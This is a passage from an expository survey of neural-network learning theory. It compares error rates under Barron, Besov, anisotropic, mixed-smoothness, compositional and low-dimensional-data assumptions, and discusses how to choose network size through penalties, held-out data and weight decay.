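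| Rule | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barron's 1994 rule, logarithms kept | W = 190; 0.0053 | W = 85; 0.012 | W = 27; 0.037 |
| Variation space, shallow ReLU | W = 52; 0.00005 | W = 406; 0.0004 | W = 903; 0.0009 |
| Besov, s = 2, fully connected | WL = 10; 0.0001 | WL = 139; 0.019 | WL = 767; 0.59 |
| Besov, s = 2, sparse | N = 100; 0.0001 | N = 19,300; 0.019 | N = 588,000; 0.59 |

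Most of the difference between the widths in the first two rows at d = 100 comes from the factor d·log n in the capacity, which only the first row includes. Including it in the second row changes the width from 903 to 26 and the error from 0.0009 to 0.035, almost the same as in Barron's rule. At d = 2 the same correction gives an error of 0.0006, so the sharper approximation rate still improves on Barron's rule by a factor of almost ten.

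For the Besov class at d = 100, an error of 0.59 is hardly better than predicting zero everywhere, which has a squared error of at most 1 when p ≥ 2 and the inputs are uniform. More data would barely help. Halving the error takes

- about 4 times as many samples under the Barron rules,
- 2^(1 + d/(2s)) = 2^26, or about 67 million, times as many for the Besov class with s = 2.

At d = 10 the Besov factor is only about 11. Part of the gap at d = 100 arises because the Barron condition assumes more in high dimension.

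### What linear methods lose

Linear methods, such as kernel ridge regression and local averaging, weight the observed outputs in a way that depends only on the inputs. Suzuki recalls a lower bound for these methods in one dimension with uniform inputs. For p < 2, and either s > 1/p or s = p = q = 1, no linear method has a worst-case squared error that falls faster than

n^(−(2s−v)/(2s+1−v)), where v = 2/p − 1.

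For s = p = q = 1, the rate for linear methods is n^(−1/2), while deep networks attain n^(−2/3) up to logarithms. With a million samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is 0.001 for a linear method and 0.0001 for a deep network. A linear method needs a hundred million samples to reach 0.0001.

When s = p = 1 and d = 1, a spike of height 1 has a Besov norm of order one however narrow it is. For example, f₀ could be a spike of height 1 that fills one of 1,000 equal cells in [0,1]. With a million samples and noise of standard deviation 1, each cell has about 1,000 samples, so the noise in its average has a standard deviation of about 0.032.

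A method that may look at the outputs sees one average some 30 standard deviations from zero. It keeps that one and sets the rest to zero, for a squared error of about 10^(−6). A linear method has to fix beforehand the factor c by which it multiplies each average, and since the spike could be in any cell, no cell deserves a larger factor than another. Its squared error is

(1−c)²·0.001 + c²·0.001,

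where the first term comes from shrinking the spike and the second from the noise in all 1,000 cells. The best choice, c = 1/2, gives 0.0005. With √n cells, the same calculation gives an error of order n^(−1/2).

David Donoho and colleagues explained this gap in general terms. A linear method does no better on the class than on a larger set, called its quadratic hull. In this example the hull also contains functions with a spike of height 0.032 in every cell, because these spikes together have the same total squared size as the single tall one. Each small spike is no taller than the noise, so even a method designed for such functions could not find them reliably.

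Suzuki points out that linear methods are slower than networks even when s > 1/p, where every function in the class is continuous, so the gap does not depend on jumps. For s = 2 and p = 1, the rates are n^(−3/4) for linear methods and n^(−4/5) for networks. For p ≥ 2, the lower bound for linear methods no longer shows that they are slower.

On the variation space, the gap between linear methods and neural networks grows with the dimension d. Parhi and Nowak proved that linear methods suffer the curse of dimensionality there, while networks do not. The approximation results suggest how large the gap is. With W functions fixed in advance, the squared approximation error is of order W^(−3/d). Balancing it against W/n gives an error of n^(−3/(d+3)), compared with n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)) for networks. At d = 1 these are n^(−3/4) and n^(−4/5), the same as for the Besov class with s = 2 and p = 1. At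 d = 100 they are n^(−0.03) and n^(−0.51), or about 0.67 and 0.0009 with a million samples. The gap grows because a kink can lie along a plane in any direction, and functions fixed in advance have to cover all the directions.

### Classification

When Y is a label, 0 or 1, the goal is usually to predict the label rather than its probability η(x). Barron's theorem applies directly, with η as f₀. Predicting label 1 wherever the estimate of η exceeds 1/2 gives an excess error (the probability of a mistake minus the smallest possible probability) of at most twice the square root of the estimate's squared error. The excess error therefore shrinks at the rate n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100, C_f = 1 and a million samples, the bound is about 0.39, which is too weak to be useful for two classes.

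One can also put the condition on the boundary between the label classes. Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers*, assume that the labels contain no noise and that each piece of the boundary is the graph of a function of d − 1 variables with a finite Fourier moment. Their networks have three hidden layers and approximate the boundary function, compare it with the remaining coordinate using a steep step, and join the pieces. For n samples with uniformly distributed inputs, the total number of neurons is of order (dn/ln(dn))^(1/2).

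The probability of a mistake is then at most of order d^(3/4)·n^(−1/4), times a logarithm. The exponent of n does not depend on d, but with d = 100 and a million samples the two powers multiply to 1, so the bound is uninformative. The result also assumes that the inputs do not concentrate near the boundary. Caragea and colleagues show that without such a condition no approximation rate is possible, because the inputs could all fall in the thin strip where the network is wrong.

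With noisy labels, the difficulty depends on how often η(X) is close to 1/2. Ko, Suh and Huo (2023), in *On Excess Risk Convergence Rates of Neural Network Classifiers*, measure this by an exponent α, such that η(X) lies within t of 1/2 with probability at most of order t^α. They assume that, locally, shallow networks approximate η with an error of order W^(−1/2), which covers a larger class than Barron's. Their networks minimize the logistic loss, a smooth substitute for counting mistakes that gradient methods can handle. The excess error is of order

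n^(−(1+α)/(3(2+α))), up to a logarithm.

The rate comes from two steps:

1. The excess logistic loss falls like n^(−1/3). An approximation error of W^(−1/2), without a square, balances a capacity term of W/n at W = n^(2/3), and both terms are then n^(−1/3).
2. A known inequality converts the excess logistic loss into excess mistakes by raising it to the power (1+α)/(2+α).

With α = 0, which imposes no condition on the noise, the rate is n^(−1/6). With α = 1 it is n^(−2/9), and it approaches n^(−1/3) as α grows. Ko and colleagues also prove that no method has a faster rate over this class, up to a logarithmic factor. The rate n^(−1/4) for functions η with a finite C_f is consistent with this result because those functions form a smaller class.

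For comparison, Ko and colleagues list the rate n^(−s(1+α)/(2s+d)), which Jean-Yves Audibert and Alexandre Tsybakov proved in 2007 for η with Hölder smoothness s. With s = 2, α = 1 and d = 100, halving the excess error takes 2^26 times as many samples, as in regression. Under the Barron-type condition it takes about 23 times as many. Ko and colleagues warn against ranking classifiers by such rates, because even a slight difference in assumptions can change the rate completely.

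## Smoothness conditions that weaken the effect of the input dimension

With 100 inputs and smoothness 2 in every direction, the Besov rule gives a squared error of 0.59 even with a million samples. The Barron rule gives a far smaller error, but in many problems there is no reason to believe that f satisfies the Barron condition. Other conditions keep the local smoothness of the Besov classes and add an assumption about how f depends on its inputs or about where the inputs lie.

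### Smoothness that differs by direction

Suppose f is rough in a few directions and very smooth in the others. For each coordinate j, take differences along that coordinate only, and require their L^p size to be at most M·t^(s_j) for all steps up to t. The functions that satisfy this for every j form an anisotropic Besov class with smoothness (s_1, …, s_d). The rates depend on these numbers only through the mean smoothness s̃, defined by

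1/s̃ = 1/s_1 + … + 1/s_d.

We can cut the cube into boxes whose side in direction j is 2^(−k/s_j). The boxes are longer in directions where f is smoother, so each direction contributes an error of about 2^(−k). The number of boxes is N = 2^(k/s_1 + … + k/s_d) = 2^(k/s̃), so the error is about N^(−s̃). When every s_j equals s, we get s̃ = s/d, which gives the usual Besov rate.

Yang and Fan proved that a sufficiently large fully connected network of width W and depth L, with many coefficients packed into each weight, has an approximation error of order (WL)^(−2s̃). With n samples, choosing WL of order n^(1/(4s̃+2)) gives a squared error of order n^(−2s̃/(2s̃+1)), up to logarithmic factors. *Deep learning is adaptive to intrinsic dimensionality of model smoothness in anisotropic Besov space* (Suzuki and Nitanda, 2019) had already obtained the same rate for sparse networks and proved that no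 method can achieve a faster one.

Take d = 100 with smoothness 2 in two directions, and vary the smoothness in the other 98. At n = 10^6, without constants and logarithms, the rule gives:

| Smoothness in the other 98 directions | s̃ | WL | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 767 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 174 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 19 | 0.0004 |
| f does not depend on them | 1 | 10 | 0.0001 |

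With smoothness 200, the 98 smooth directions together add 0.49 to 1/s̃, about as much as one direction with smoothness 2. With smoothness 20, they add 4.9. The smoothness of these directions therefore has to grow in proportion to their number, which is a strong requirement.

The third row is also far from a guarantee. Restoring the logarithms in Yang and Fan's theorem raises the error from 0.0004 to about 0.15. They warn that the constant may still grow exponentially with d, and Suzuki and Nitanda's construction shows how large such a constant can be. All its splines have the same order, which must exceed the largest smoothness. With order 201 and d = 100, each spline takes about 24 million neurons per layer, and more than 10^230 splines overlap the cube at the coarsest level.

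The smooth directions need not be the coordinate axes. Suzuki and Nitanda also treat functions h(Ax + b), where A is an unknown matrix and h has direction-dependent smoothness. A network can learn A in its first layer, but a linear method has no such layer. Suppose f(x) = h(w·x), with h of smoothness 2 in L¹ and d = 100. The network's squared error falls like n^(−0.8), and they prove that no linear method's worst-case error falls faster than about n^(−0.51). This bound is optimistic for linear methods. With q = ∞ the class contains single ReLU neurons, for which balancing the errors gave a linear rate of only n^(−0.03).

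For the class to be learnable, the mean smoothness s̃ must also exceed 1/p − 1/2 if the inputs have a bounded density, or 1/p if they may have any distribution. When p = 1, s̃ = 0.67 satisfies the first condition but not the second.

Invariance is evidence for this kind of smoothness. Suzuki and Nitanda give the example of image recognition, where the label should not change when the picture shifts slightly. Practitioners rely on this when they add shifted copies of images to the training data. With a simulator or a controlled experiment, you can test the assumption by varying one input at a time and measuring the response. But a few known invariances are not enough, because the case in the table requires 98 of 100 directions to be very smooth. A shift also moves different images in different directions in pixel space, so no single matrix A can capture it. Capturing it requires a nonlinear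 change of coordinates, which the composition models below allow.

### Mixed smoothness and sparse grids

In two variables, ordinary smoothness 2 bounds the derivatives of f of total order at most 2. Mixed smoothness 2 bounds all derivatives of order at most 2 in each variable separately, up to ∂⁴f/∂x₁²∂x₂². With d variables, the highest of these has order 2d. The general definition, for any s > 0, uses differences instead of derivatives. For every set J of coordinates, the difference of f in all of those coordinates at once, with steps t_j, must have L^p norm at most M times the product of t_j^s over J.

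Suzuki points out that this class contains additive models, f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), and sums of products of one-variable functions, provided the one-variable functions have smoothness s.

The gain comes from bumps with different widths in different directions. Let a bump have width 2^(−k_j) in coordinate j. Under mixed smoothness, its coefficient is typically of order 2^(−s(k_1 + … + k_d)), so a bump that is narrow in several directions at once matters very little. A **sparse grid**, an idea that goes back to Sergei Smolyak's work of 1963, therefore keeps only the bumps with k_1 + … + k_d ≤ K. The error is about 2^(−sK), up to powers of K. A full grid keeps every combination of levels up to K. With 2^k bumps per coordinate at level k, the counts for K = 10 are:

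| d | Sparse grid | Full grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,047 | 2,047 |
| 2 | 20,481 | 4.2 million |
| 10 | 128 million | about 10^33 |

For large K the sparse grid has of order 2^K·K^(d−1) bumps. The exponential part no longer contains d, but d reappears as a power of K, which is a logarithm of the number of bumps. The same thing happens to the error from n samples. In Yang and Fan's theorem for fully connected networks it is of order

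n^(−2s/(2s+1))·(log n)^(8s/(2s+1) + 4d − 4).

For d = 10, s = 2 and n = 10^6, the first factor is 0.000016 and the second is about 10^45, so the bound is about 10^40, far larger than the error from predicting zero. The matching rule for the network's size gives WL of about 5·10^20. The bound falls below 1 only when n reaches about 10^120.

Barron's condition has a similar weakness, since C_f is often exponentially large in d, as he warned in 1993.

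Some of the logarithmic factor comes from the proof. In this example with p = q = 2, Suzuki's bound for sparse networks has log n to the power 11 instead of 39.2, which is still far too large to be useful. For most values of q, a power of log n that grows with d is unavoidable as n grows, because Suzuki's lower bound for every method also contains one. In this example, the lower bound contains (log n)^7.2.

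These formulas describe the limit of large n at fixed d, and they exaggerate the difficulty at moderate n. For d = 10 and K = 10, for example, K^(d−1) is a billion, but only 92,378 combinations of levels add up to exactly 10. Suzuki has a second bound that uses a sharper count. If p < 2 and q ≤ 2, or if q ≤ 1, it gives

n^(−2s/(2s + 1 + log₂ e))·(log n)²,

with no d in either exponent. For s = 2 and a million samples this is about 0.04, before a constant that he does not specify.

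Suzuki notes that mixed smoothness in L² is closely related to Barron's condition. Mixed smoothness requires a finite integral of |f̂(ω)|² times the product of (1 + ω_j²)^s over all coordinates. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such a function has a finite C_f for every d whenever s > 3/2. For s = 2, C_f is at most √d·(π/2)^(d/2) times the mixed-smoothness norm. This factor is about 30 for d = 10 and about 6·10^10 for d = 100, so here too the dimension moves from the exponent into the constant.

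Mixed smoothness depends on the choice of axes. The product σ(x₁)σ(x₂), which is not a Barron function, has mixed smoothness 1 + 1/p because its kinks are aligned with the axes. The function |x₁ + … + x_d|, whose kink is diagonal, is a Barron function, but its difference in all d coordinates with step h is of order h on a strip of thickness about h. Its mixed smoothness is therefore at most (1 + 1/p)/d, or 0.15 for d = 10 and p = 2.

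The assumption suits problems where each input has its own meaning, such as age or dose, and the effects of the inputs add or multiply. It is a poor fit for pixels, or for any inputs that rotated coordinates would describe equally well. A sharp threshold on a sum of inputs is evidence against it.

### Functions built from simpler functions

A function of many variables may be a chain of steps that each involve only a few. Schmidt-Hieber writes it as f₀ = g_q ∘ … ∘ g₁ ∘ g₀, where every component of step i depends on at most t_i variables and has Hölder smoothness s_i. The smoothness that counts for step i is

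s_i* = s_i · min(s_(i+1), 1) · … · min(s_q, 1),

and the squared error is, up to logarithms, the largest of the quantities n^(−2s_i*/(2s_i* + t_i)). He also proved that no method has a faster rate, provided no step depends on more variables than any earlier stage passes on.

The factors min(s, 1) describe how errors pass from inner functions to outer ones. If the outer function is Lipschitz, an error ε in its input changes the output by at most a constant times ε. If it behaves like a square root near zero, an error of 0.0001 in its input can change the output by 0.01. Smoothness beyond 1 in the outer function does not shrink the inner error.

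As an example, let f(x) = g(h(x₁, x₂)), where x has 100 coordinates. The inner step has t = 2 and the outer step has t = 1. Without logarithms and constants, a million samples give:

| Smoothness of h | Smoothness of g | s* of h | Rate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | n^(−2/3) | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | n^(−1/2) | 0.001 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 | n^(−1/3) | 0.01 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | n^(−1/5) | 0.06 |

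In the third row, h is rough, and a smooth g does not make up for it. In the fourth, g is rough too, which makes the rate worse. A rough h slows the rate most when h has many variables, because t_i is in the exponent. If h had one variable instead of two, the rate in the third row would be n^(−1/2).

The same function can have several such decompositions, and the best one determines the rate. Every continuous function on the cube has a decomposition, because Andrei Kolmogorov proved in 1957 that it can be built from sums and compositions of one-variable functions. Those one-variable functions are generally very rough, so the restrictive assumption is that the steps are smooth and each depend on few variables.

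A deep network suits such functions because it can compute the steps in order. Kohler and Langer build one small network for each component. The networks for components at the same level run side by side in the same layers, and the next level takes their outputs as inputs. Joining two networks this way adds their depths but does not multiply their sizes. Suppose 128 inputs combine in pairs, the 64 results combine in pairs again, and so on. The function has seven levels and 127 components of two variables each. If each component has smoothness 2, the rate is n^(−2/3), the same as for a single component.

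Their rule for Lipschitz components with smoothness s ≥ 1 and at most t variables is a depth of order log n and a width of order

n^(t/(2(2s+t))),

taking the largest value over all components. A network of fixed width with about that many layers, times log n, has the same rate. For s = 2 and t = 2, a million samples give a width of 10 without constants. Their construction includes constants, and with these each such component takes at least 24,576 neurons per layer.

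Schmidt-Hieber's networks are sparse, and all their weights lie between −1 and 1. For the first row of the table, his rule gives about 1,400 nonzero parameters, again ignoring constants, and a depth of at least 120 layers.

The logarithmic factors weaken both guarantees. At a million samples, Schmidt-Hieber's factor of (log n)³ raises the error in the first row from 0.0001 to 0.26, and Kohler and Langer's factor of (log n)⁶ raises it to about 700. Schmidt-Hieber thinks part of his factor comes from the method of proof.

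Methods that use a fixed basis cannot exploit this structure. For functions of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h has smoothness s ≤ 1, Schmidt-Hieber proved that estimators built from a wavelet series converge no faster than n^(−2s/(2s+d)), whichever wavelets they keep. With d = 100, s = 1 and n = 10⁶ samples, this rate is 0.76, compared with 0.0001 for networks.

All these rates are for the mean squared error. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the error of ReLU least squares at the worst point of the domain can fall as slowly as n^(−1/(d+1)), however smooth f₀ is. Networks with smooth activation functions do adapt to compositions when the error is measured at the worst point.

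The best evidence that a function is a composition is knowledge of how its output arises. Kohler and Langer give the example of technical systems, which engineers build from modules that may themselves consist of modules. A wiring diagram or the source code of a simulator then shows which variables enter each step. A composition can also be checked against data. If x₁ and x₂ affect the output only through h(x₁, x₂), two settings of them with the same h must give the same output whenever the other inputs are held fixed. For images and language, Schmidt-Hieber says only that a hidden hierarchy with few variables per step is conceivable. The success of deep networks on images and language is consistent with such a hierarchy but does not establish it.

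### Data that fill only a few dimensions

The inputs may occupy only a small part of the cube. If they lie on a curve, only about K of the K^d cells of side 1/K contain data, and a local-averaging method can ignore the others.

*Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Nakada and Imaizumi, 2019) measures intrinsic dimension with the Minkowski dimension. A set has Minkowski dimension d* if the number of cubes of side ε needed to cover it grows like ε^(−d*) as ε shrinks. For a smooth surface, this equals the ordinary dimension. The definition also covers jagged sets such as the Koch curve, a fractal in the plane with dimension about 1.26.

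For a Hölder function of smoothness s and any d* above the Minkowski dimension of the data, they prove a squared error of order

n^(−2s/(2s+d*))·(log n)²,

with about n^(d*/(2s+d*)) nonzero parameters and a depth that does not grow with n. No method has a faster rate over all such data. The network has a small subnetwork for each cube that contains data. Adding up the outputs of neighbouring cubes would mix their approximations, so the network adds up only cubes that lie apart and then takes the maximum over a fixed number of such groups.

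The full dimension d remains in the constants. The bound on the number of parameters contains the factor d^(d*), a polynomial in d of very high degree. For handwritten digits with 784 pixels and d* = 13, this factor is about 4·10^37, and the bound on the depth is about 4,700 layers.

Nakada and Imaizumi estimated the dimension of two standard image collections with three methods, using 30,000 images from each:

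| Data | Number of inputs | Estimates of d* |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 784 | 13, 29, 37 |
| CIFAR-10, photographs of objects | 1,024 | 9, 26, 28 |

All the estimates are far below the number of inputs, which supports the assumption, but they differ too much to predict sample sizes. With s = 2, cutting the squared error by a factor of ten takes about 18,000 times as many samples if d* = 13 and about 2·10^10 times as many if d* = 37.

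Their experiments agree with the theory in direction. With 128 inputs on spheres of dimension 4, 16, 64 and 100, the error of a trained network was smaller when the dimension was lower, and it fell faster for dimensions 4 and 16 than for 64 and 100. They also added noise of increasing dimension to the MNIST images. The error fell like n^(−0.20) without noise and like n^(−0.16) with 100-dimensional noise. This difference is small, and the samples had only 100 to 500 images.

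On low-dimensional data, nearest-neighbour and kernel methods, like networks, attain rates that depend on the dimension of the data. However, the known proofs for these methods require more regular data than Nakada and Imaizumi's proof for networks.

*Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025) notes that, unlike mixed smoothness, the assumption still holds after any invertible linear change of coordinates. This matters when the inputs are features from another trained network, because those features have no natural choice of axes.

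Real data rarely lie exactly on a surface, and Suzuki and Nitanda object that a little noise in every input brings back the full dimension d. *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning* (2026) therefore studies data that lie only close to a d*-dimensional surface. According to *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, removing the remaining effect of d from the rate for such data is an open problem.

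Suzuki and Nitanda put the assumption on f instead of on the inputs. If f hardly changes with the noise, it is very smooth in the directions the noise adds, so those directions contribute little to 1/s̃ even though the data fill all d dimensions.

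## Choosing the size when the smoothness is unknown

Every size rule so far needs the smoothness s or the Barron norm, and nobody knows either beforehand. A wrong guess can increase the error. For a Besov function with s = 2, d = 10 and a million samples, the rule gives about 19,300 splines and a total squared error of 0.039, ignoring constants and logarithms. Assuming s = 1 would give 100,000 splines and an error of 0.11, and assuming s = 4 would give 2,150 splines and an error of 0.049. The two ways to avoid guessing are to choose the size using the data and to make the network very wide while limiting its weights.

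### A penalty that chooses the width

In his 1994 paper Barron also gives a method that doesn't need C_f. He assigns every network θ with rounded weights a complexity ℓ(θ). The only requirement is that exp(−ℓ(θ)), summed over all networks of one width, comes to at most 1. One can read ℓ(θ) as the length of a code that singles out θ, or as minus the logarithm of its prior probability. For each width W, he picks the network that minimizes

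average of (Yᵢ − f_θ(Xᵢ))² + λ·ℓ(θ)/n.

He then adds 2 ln(1 + W) to the complexity to account for the choice of W, and compares the best networks across widths. He similarly adds 2 ln(1 + C) to account for the choice of a bound C on the outgoing weights.

Suppose Y lies in a known interval of length b and λ exceeds 5b²/3. Barron's theorem then bounds the expected squared error by a constant times the smallest value, over all widths and all rounded networks, of

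(squared distance from f_θ to f₀) + λ·(total complexity)/n.

The constant is 7 for λ = 2b² and 2.5 for λ = 3b². Because the minimum is over all widths, the method does about as well as it would if the best width were known in advance. For a function with finite C_f, the error is of the same order as when C_f is known.

Searching over widths adds little to the total complexity because the term for the choice of width is only logarithmic. With d = 100, C_f = 1 and a million samples, the rule for known C_f gives W = 27 and 2,755 parameters. At roughly ln n per parameter, the parameters contribute about 38,000 to the complexity, while the choice of W = 27 adds 6.7.

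The choice of λ is less well justified. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², a coding argument suggests λ = 2σ², and Barron notes that similar bounds hold in that case, but he has no proof for other noise. With b = 1 and σ = 0.1, the provable λ is over 80 times larger than 2σ². The selected width shrinks like 1/√λ, so it would be about a ninth as large.

The choice of prior also matters, because Barron's sigmoid networks may need large incoming weights to approximate a step. A Cauchy prior has slowly falling tails, so it penalizes a weight of size t by about 2 ln t, which is small enough for his proof to work. A standard normal prior's penalty of t²/2 is too large.

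### A held-out set

Practitioners more often choose the size by testing:

1. Set aside a random fifth of the samples.
2. Train one network on the rest for each pair (W, L) on a grid, such as W = 8, 16, …, 1,024 and L = 2, 4, 8, 16.
3. Compute each network's average squared error on the held-out samples and keep the network with the smallest.
4. If time allows, retrain a network of that size on all n samples.

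This grid has 32 networks but only 11 different values of WL. The Besov rule for fully connected networks specifies only WL, so the held-out samples are also used to choose between shapes with the same WL.

The procedure loses accuracy in three places compared with knowing the best size. I will keep using the example with d = 10, s = 2 and a million samples.

- **The grid is coarse.** Doubling W or L quadruples the capacity (WL)², so some network on the grid is within a factor of two of the best capacity. That adds at most about 11% to the error.
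- **Training uses fewer samples.** Going from 1,000,000 samples to 800,000 raises the error by about 7%. Under the Barron rate at d = 100 it would be about 12%.
- **The test is noisy.** Suppose two networks have squared errors of 0.020 and 0.022, their errors are unrelated, and the noise in Y has variance 1. On 200,000 held-out samples, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.0009, so the better network usually wins. If it doesn't, the loss is only 0.002.

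Comparing K networks on m held-out samples adds an error from test noise that depends on K only through ln K, which is also why searching over widths added little error in the Barron case. A large grid of sizes therefore adds little statistical error, though training every network in it may take too much computation.

Hold-out selection also has an advantage over every size formula, because the formulas leave out constants and sometimes logarithms, which can matter more than the exponent at realistic n. The held-out error reflects these factors and is measured on the networks that training actually produced.

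Comparing architectures takes computing time. Agapiou, Castillo and Egels (2026), in *Leveraging tails for adaptation*, call it particularly demanding, and point out that practitioners instead use networks wider or deeper than needed to balance approximation and estimation error.

### Limiting the weights instead of the width

A limit on the path norm can take the place of a limit on the width. For a network Σ_k a_k σ(b_k·x + c_k), with the factor 1/W now absorbed into a_k, the path norm is Σ_k |a_k| (‖b_k‖₁ + |c_k|). To see what the limit does, replace the noise by random signs εᵢ = ±1 and ask how well a network can match them. The **Rademacher complexity** of a class is the average, over the signs, of the largest value of (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ f(Xᵢ) that any f in the class attains. For inputs in [−1,1]^d and networks with path norm at most Q, it is at most

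2Q·√(2 ln(2d)/n).

E, Ma and Wu (2018), in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, give a short proof, with the bias treated as the weight on a constant input:

1. Rescale every neuron so that its incoming weights have total absolute size 1. The network is then a combination of normalized neurons whose outgoing weights have total size at most Q.
2. Such a combination matches the signs at most Q times as well as the single best neuron does. The width drops out here, since spreading the weight over more neurons can't beat putting it all on the best one.
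3. Remove σ. It never increases the distance between two numbers, and a standard lemma shows that removing it can't lower the complexity. Allowing either sign for the match costs a factor of 2.
4. A linear function u·x with ‖u‖₁ = 1 matches the signs best when u picks out one coordinate, with a plus or a minus. That leaves 2d candidates. Each one's match is an average of n random signs times numbers of size at most 1, and the largest of the 2d is on average at most √(2 ln(2d)/n).

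For Q = 10, d = 100 and n = 10^6, the bound is about 0.065 for any width from ten neurons to ten million. The parameter count P grows with width, and P/n exceeds 1 once the width passes about 10,000.

### Why weight decay limits the path norm

Hardly anyone trains with a path-norm penalty; the usual choice is weight decay, which penalizes squared weights. For a shallow ReLU network, the two penalties have the same minimizers, provided the path norm measures each neuron's incoming weights, including the bias, by their Euclidean length.

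Let w be the vector of a neuron's incoming weights and bias. The rescaling used earlier for the Barron norm, which multiplies a by some t > 0 and divides w by t, keeps the function but changes (a² + ‖w‖²)/2. That quantity is at least |a|·‖w‖, with equality when |a| = ‖w‖. For example, a neuron with a = 8 and ‖w‖ = 0.5 has a weight-decay penalty of 32.1. Rescaling it to a = 2 and ‖w‖ = 2 lowers the penalty to 4, which equals |a|·‖w‖. At a minimizer of the objective, rescaling can't lower the penalty any further, so the network's weight decay equals its path norm. Yang and Zhou prove this equivalence and credit the observation to Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues. If training stops before reaching a minimum, the weight decay and path norm may differ.

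A penalty on a sum of absolute values tends to set many terms exactly to zero, which is why at least one best fit with a BV² penalty has at most n neurons for n samples. Parhi and Nowak give a bound of n − (d + 1) when the biases are free and the network also has a linear term. Increasing the width beyond the bound doesn't change the minimum. With a million samples and d = 100, though, this guarantee requires nearly a million neurons and about 10^8 parameters.

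### Guarantees for wide shallow networks

E and colleagues minimize half the average squared residual plus λ times the path norm, with

λ ≥ λ_n = 4·√(2 ln(2d)/n).

They assume that f₀ is a Barron function with values between 0 and 1, and they clip the network's output to that range. Without noise, the squared error is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

‖f₀‖_B²/W + λ‖f₀‖_B + (‖f₀‖_B + √ln(n/δ))/√n,

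where norms below 1 count as 1. Noise with light tails adds only logarithmic factors. The width appears only in the first term, so more neurons never hurt the bound, and any W ≥ √n gives a rate of n^(−1/2) up to logarithms.

The threshold λ_n depends only on n and d, so one can set the penalty without knowing the Barron norm, though the quality of the result still depends on that norm. For d = 100 and a million samples, λ_n is 0.013. The resulting rate is slightly slower than the minimax rate, n^(−0.50) instead of n^(−0.51) at d = 100.

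The proof compares the fitted network with one whose neurons are drawn at random, which has path norm at most 2‖f₀‖_B at any width. The fitted network's penalized error is no larger than the random network's. This limits the fitted network's path norm, and the Rademacher bound then limits the gap between its training and population error. E and colleagues call such a bound "a priori" because it depends on f₀ and not on the trained weights. Bounds computed from trained weights can be useless, and E and colleagues cite a study in which the best of several was around 10^5 for real two-layer networks.

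They also trained networks of width 10,000 on two-class versions of standard image collections:

| Data | Samples | Penalty | Test accuracy | Path norm / √n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two of the ten classes | 10,000 | none | 84.5% | 58 |
| CIFAR-10, two of the ten classes | 10,000 | path norm | 86.9% | 0.14 |
| MNIST, digits 0–4 against 5–9 | 60,000 | none | 98.8% | 58 |
| MNIST, digits 0–4 against 5–9 | 60,000 | path norm | 97.8% | 0.27 |

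The penalty cuts the path norm by a factor of several hundred and barely changes the accuracy, but the bound is still uninformative. On MNIST the bound on the gap between training and test error multiplies the last column by about 15, which gives 4 for a loss that can't exceed 1/2. The experiments also used a tenth of λ_n, a value the theorem doesn't cover. They do support the claim about width, since the path norm grew with the width without the penalty and stayed almost constant with it.

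Parhi and Nowak get the faster minimax rate for weight decay. If the roughness of f₀, measured by the BV² seminorm, is at most C and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the squared error is of order

C^(2d/(2d+3))·(σ²/n)^((d+3)/(2d+3)),

up to logarithms and a factor that depends on d. In high dimension the error is nearly proportional to C. But their estimator uses C as a limit, and the matching strength of weight decay depends on C and on the data, so the unknown norm is back.

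In Yang and Zhou's theorems for wide shallow networks, which cover both Barron-type and Hölder functions, one can either limit the path norm to M or add λ times the path norm to the average squared residual. For d = 10 and a million samples, their formulas give these values without constants and logarithms:

| Target | Minimum width | Limit M | Penalty λ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hölder, s = 1 | 100,000 | 562 | 0.00018 | 0.1 |
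| Hölder, s = 2 | 19,300 | 85 | 0.00023 | 0.019 |
| Hölder, s = 4 | 2,150 | 6.8 | 0.00032 | 0.0022 |
| variation norm at most 1 | 406 | 1 | 0.00041 | 0.0004 |

All four rates are minimax up to a logarithm.

A width of 100,000 is enough for every row, so the width no longer has to match the smoothness. The limit M still has to match the smoothness, and it varies by a factor of more than 500. The penalty varies by a factor of only 2.3, but the guarantee is very sensitive to it. Li and colleagues extended the regression results to noise with Gaussian-like tails and to the path norm with ‖b‖₁.

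### Deep networks

Yang and Fan point out that the sparse networks of Suzuki and Schmidt-Hieber are hard to use in practice because one has to search for the nonzero weights. A network with ten inputs and five hidden layers of 100 neurons has 41,601 parameters, and there are more than 10^2,600 ways to choose which 1,400 of them are nonzero. Fully connected networks avoid this search, but their size still has to match the smoothness s.

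Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function removes the need for both sparsity and growing depth. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) shows that networks of constant depth attain minimax rates for arbitrarily high smoothness, with explicit control of the weights.

Another approach uses weight decay. Zhang and Wang (2022), in *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression*, study parallel networks, which add up the outputs of many separate deep subnetworks, each with a width of order d. A subnetwork with L hidden layers has L + 1 weight matrices. When its output is multiplied by a, the weight decay penalty is smallest if the factor is spread evenly over all the matrices, and the penalty is then proportional to |a|^(2/(L+1)). For L = 1 this is the absolute value, as before.

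Greater depth makes the penalty favour a few large subnetworks over many small ones. With L = 9, the penalty on each subnetwork is 10·|a|^0.2, in suitable units. It is 10 for one subnetwork with a = 1, but totals 63 for ten subnetworks with a = 0.1. With L = 1, the two totals are equal. Training with weight decay therefore acts like a search for a few useful bumps, which suits Besov functions with small p.

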